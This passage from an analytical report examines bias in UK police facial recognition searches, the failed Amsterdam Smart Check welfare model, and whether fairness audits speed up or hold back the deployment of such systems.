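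Wilding and Boffey's December 2025 investigation, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, according to its papers. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

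These two percentages come from council papers that the reporters saw, and the Home Office's summary doesn't include them. But other official statements are consistent with the reporters' account. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Jones (2026) explains that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces and balances fairness against the need to find true matches.

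At 25,000 searches a month, the fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead. How much police lost depends on how many of those leads were right. If the higher threshold worked as 0.90 did in the laboratory, finding 92% of true matches and no false ones, then about 15% of searches were for someone in the database. In every 100 searches, at most 15 of the original 56 leads could then have been right, and at least 41 would have pointed only to innocent people.

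That calculation is probably too harsh on the police, because the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, while police often have only blurred camera footage. A strict threshold may discard many true matches when the picture is poor. The forces could have settled this by checking how many of the lost leads had ever identified the right person. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology only becomes useful if its users accept the bias.

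The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold police now use. The Home Office did say that at the setting police use, the software finds the true match in over 99% of searches. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold must be about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds in the test, at least a tenth of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match. The live database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, so false positives could be more common in practice. The Home Office said the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances".

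The Home Office received draft findings in March 2024, according to another of Jones's answers, but published the report only in December 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

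### The human check that was meant to make the bias tolerable

The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match, and that police treat a match as a lead, not as evidence. That is a reasonable safeguard if officers follow it. In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and that some acted without enough further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. In a few cases, over-reliance on a match led to inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that officers had submitted blurred pictures and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

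Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. In a joint statement, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, criticised the use of the technology without adequate safeguards. DIGIT reports that the commissioners attributed the lack of known harm more to luck than to design.

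Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, which shows how human review can fail. Choudhury complained to Thames Valley Police and learned that face recognition had flagged him as a possible suspect. The force acknowledged that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology" but concluded that there had been no racial profiling, because officers had made their own assessment of the pictures. Those officers were assessing a face that the software had already selected for its similarity, so their mistake and the software's were not independent.

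Police could have used better software instead of choosing between a strict threshold and a biased search. *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, an article in Biometric Update, reports that the version in use was about five years old. In tests of Cognitec's products between 2018 and 2024, the false match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%.

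The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia, that showed no statistically significant bias at suitable settings. In March 2026, Jones told Parliament that police would test it in the coming months before anyone decided on a wider rollout. In November, the government also promised an independent watchdog, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

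### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took more care than any of these organisations. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review, 2025) follows the city's Smart Check project. The city wanted a model that would select welfare applications for further investigation, find more errors than its caseworkers did and wrongly suspect fewer people.

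Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. In tests on past cases, the first version still wrongly flagged people of non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people, and men more often than women. The developers reweighted the training cases, which shrank these gaps. In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications.

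In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The correction had worked on past investigations, but those were not a random sample of applicants, because caseworkers had chosen many of them after a tip or a suspicion.

Chance may explain part of the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of each sex, chance alone would typically move the gap by 1.5 percentage points. A pilot large enough to measure a small gap precisely would also expose many more people to the model.

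The model also did no better than the caseworkers, and Amsterdam abandoned it in November 2023. Some applicants faced an unnecessary investigation during the pilot, which can be frightening for someone who depends on welfare. But the harm lasted for months instead of years, because the city had planned to compare the results with its goals before going further. Some members of a council that represents welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start, and a fairer version would not have satisfied them.

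### Whether audits encourage premature deployment

Critics of audits argue that they make such systems easier to introduce. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* sets out the reasoning. The company pays the auditor, which creates pressure to choose measures that the system will pass. The company then presents the pass as proof that the system is fair in general. This gives it a defence in court, its own staff stop worrying, and regulators scrutinize the system less. The system therefore goes into use sooner, or stays in use longer, than it would have without the audit.

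Each step is plausible, but the post's examples don't establish the last one. The post says Amazon kept its hiring algorithm, but according to news reports, the company abandoned it. The post also says developers removed race from the health-cost algorithm, which never used race.

The cases above don't fit the argument neatly either. Rite Aid had not validated its system, so it had no result to cite in its defense. Epic's accuracy figures may well have encouraged hospitals to trust its model, but they measured how well it predicted, not whether it was biased. British police had used face recognition on the national database for about a decade before they received the laboratory's findings, which made the system harder to defend. The problem there was that police chiefs tolerated a fault they knew about.

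The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) found that the Metropolitan Police had not published an evaluation of racial or gender bias before its trials of live face recognition, which scans passers-by with cameras.

The Metropolitan Police paused live face recognition, and a 2023 National Physical Laboratory test gave the force the confidence to resume, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Campaigners objected that the first results did not break accuracy down by ethnicity. A later report did, and found a significant imbalance between ethnic groups at lower thresholds. The UK government has since cited independent testing to argue that face recognition could soon "effectively eliminate bias in identification".

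The test clearly influenced deployment in London. Calling that deployment premature would also require showing that the system was not ready, and the force's results at a threshold of 0.6 do not suggest this. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. A false alert can still be serious for the person identified. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, has sued the force after it wrongly identified him and, by his account, detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

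Audits can encourage some bad deployments and still reduce the total number. Suppose that 100 organisations are considering a system, and that 40 of these systems would do harm. Without audits, half the organisations hold back out of caution, so 20 harmful systems go into use. With audits, every system that passes goes into use, so the total falls if fewer than 20 of the harmful systems pass.

| Harmful systems that audits catch | Harmful systems in use with audits | Change from 20 without audits |
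|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 | 10 | 10 fewer |
| 20 of 40 | 20 | None |
| 10 of 40 | 30 | 10 more |

In this example, audits help only if they catch a larger share of harmful systems than organisations would have avoided out of caution without an audit. The critics are therefore most likely to be right about weak audits in fields where organisations would otherwise hesitate, such as policing or welfare. Even a weak audit does little to reduce caution in organisations that would deploy anyway, as Rite Aid did, because they had little to begin with.

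Nobody seems to have measured either share. In the experiment on promises of fairness, such a promise did not make professionals follow an AI's advice more closely, but the experiment looked at individual users, while managers, lawyers and politicians decide whether to deploy a system. A researcher could study that decision directly by giving procurement officers the same description of a system with and without an audit certificate and asking whether they would buy it.

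### Systems that testing delayed or stopped

When Essex Police bought live face recognition, its evidence that the system would not discriminate included American government test results from the supplier, according to an assessment by the force (Essex Police, 2026). The test results therefore helped the purchase go ahead. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reports that Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, obtained an equality assessment from the force and criticised the assessment's method as poor and inconsistent.

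Essex Police's 2026 assessment also lists a review of a false alert in October 2024, controlled tests by Cambridge University and an independent academic review. The force then paused its deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

An official laboratory test of the same supplier's software was more favourable. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds it examined most closely. Laboratory tests and tests of a force's own deployments can disagree because lighting, camera angles and watchlists differ. The local tests were worth doing because a force that had read only the laboratory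 result might have kept using the software.

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after a pilot, and Amazon dropped its hiring tool after an internal review. Rotterdam suspended its welfare-fraud model in 2021, after outside reviewers criticised it. In each case the organisation could still stop easily, or faced enough criticism to make continuing difficult. British forces, by contrast, already relied on the searches in 2024 and had no replacement ready. An audit probably has more influence on whether an organisation buys a tool than on whether it keeps one its staff use every day.

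### Why cases cannot give rates

Journalists and courts investigate failures much more often than successes, so a collection of cases will include too few models that an audit stopped before they could harm anyone. It will also include too few of the less visible failures. Robert Williams knew that police had arrested him for a crime he did not commit, but a patient whose sepsis a model missed may never learn that the hospital used one.

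Calculating an error rate requires a count of every use of the system as well as the errors. Police forces in England and Wales ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, according to POST, but there seems to be no comparable count of the innocent people they investigated. A member of Parliament asked in January 2026 whether the government had estimated the number of misidentifications, and Jones answered by referring to the coming inspection. Big Brother Watch says that police do not log their use of these searches, so people could become suspects without knowing why.

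Even with a complete count, the false alert rate depends on the denominator. The ten false alerts in London were about one in 208 alerts, or roughly one in 330,000 faces scanned. POST's 0.0003% false positive rate is based on faces scanned. A passer-by wondering about the risk of walking past a camera needs that rate, while an officer deciding how to approach someone after an alert needs the rate per alert. Neither rate applies to searches of the national database, which use different software and worse pictures.

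Case collections also include many public bodies, partly because outsiders can request their records. Big Brother Watch got the Essex assessment under freedom of information law, and reporters covered Smart Check with the city's cooperation. Private companies have no duty to release records on request, and the details about Rite Aid became public through a regulator's investigation, more than three years after the company stopped using the system.
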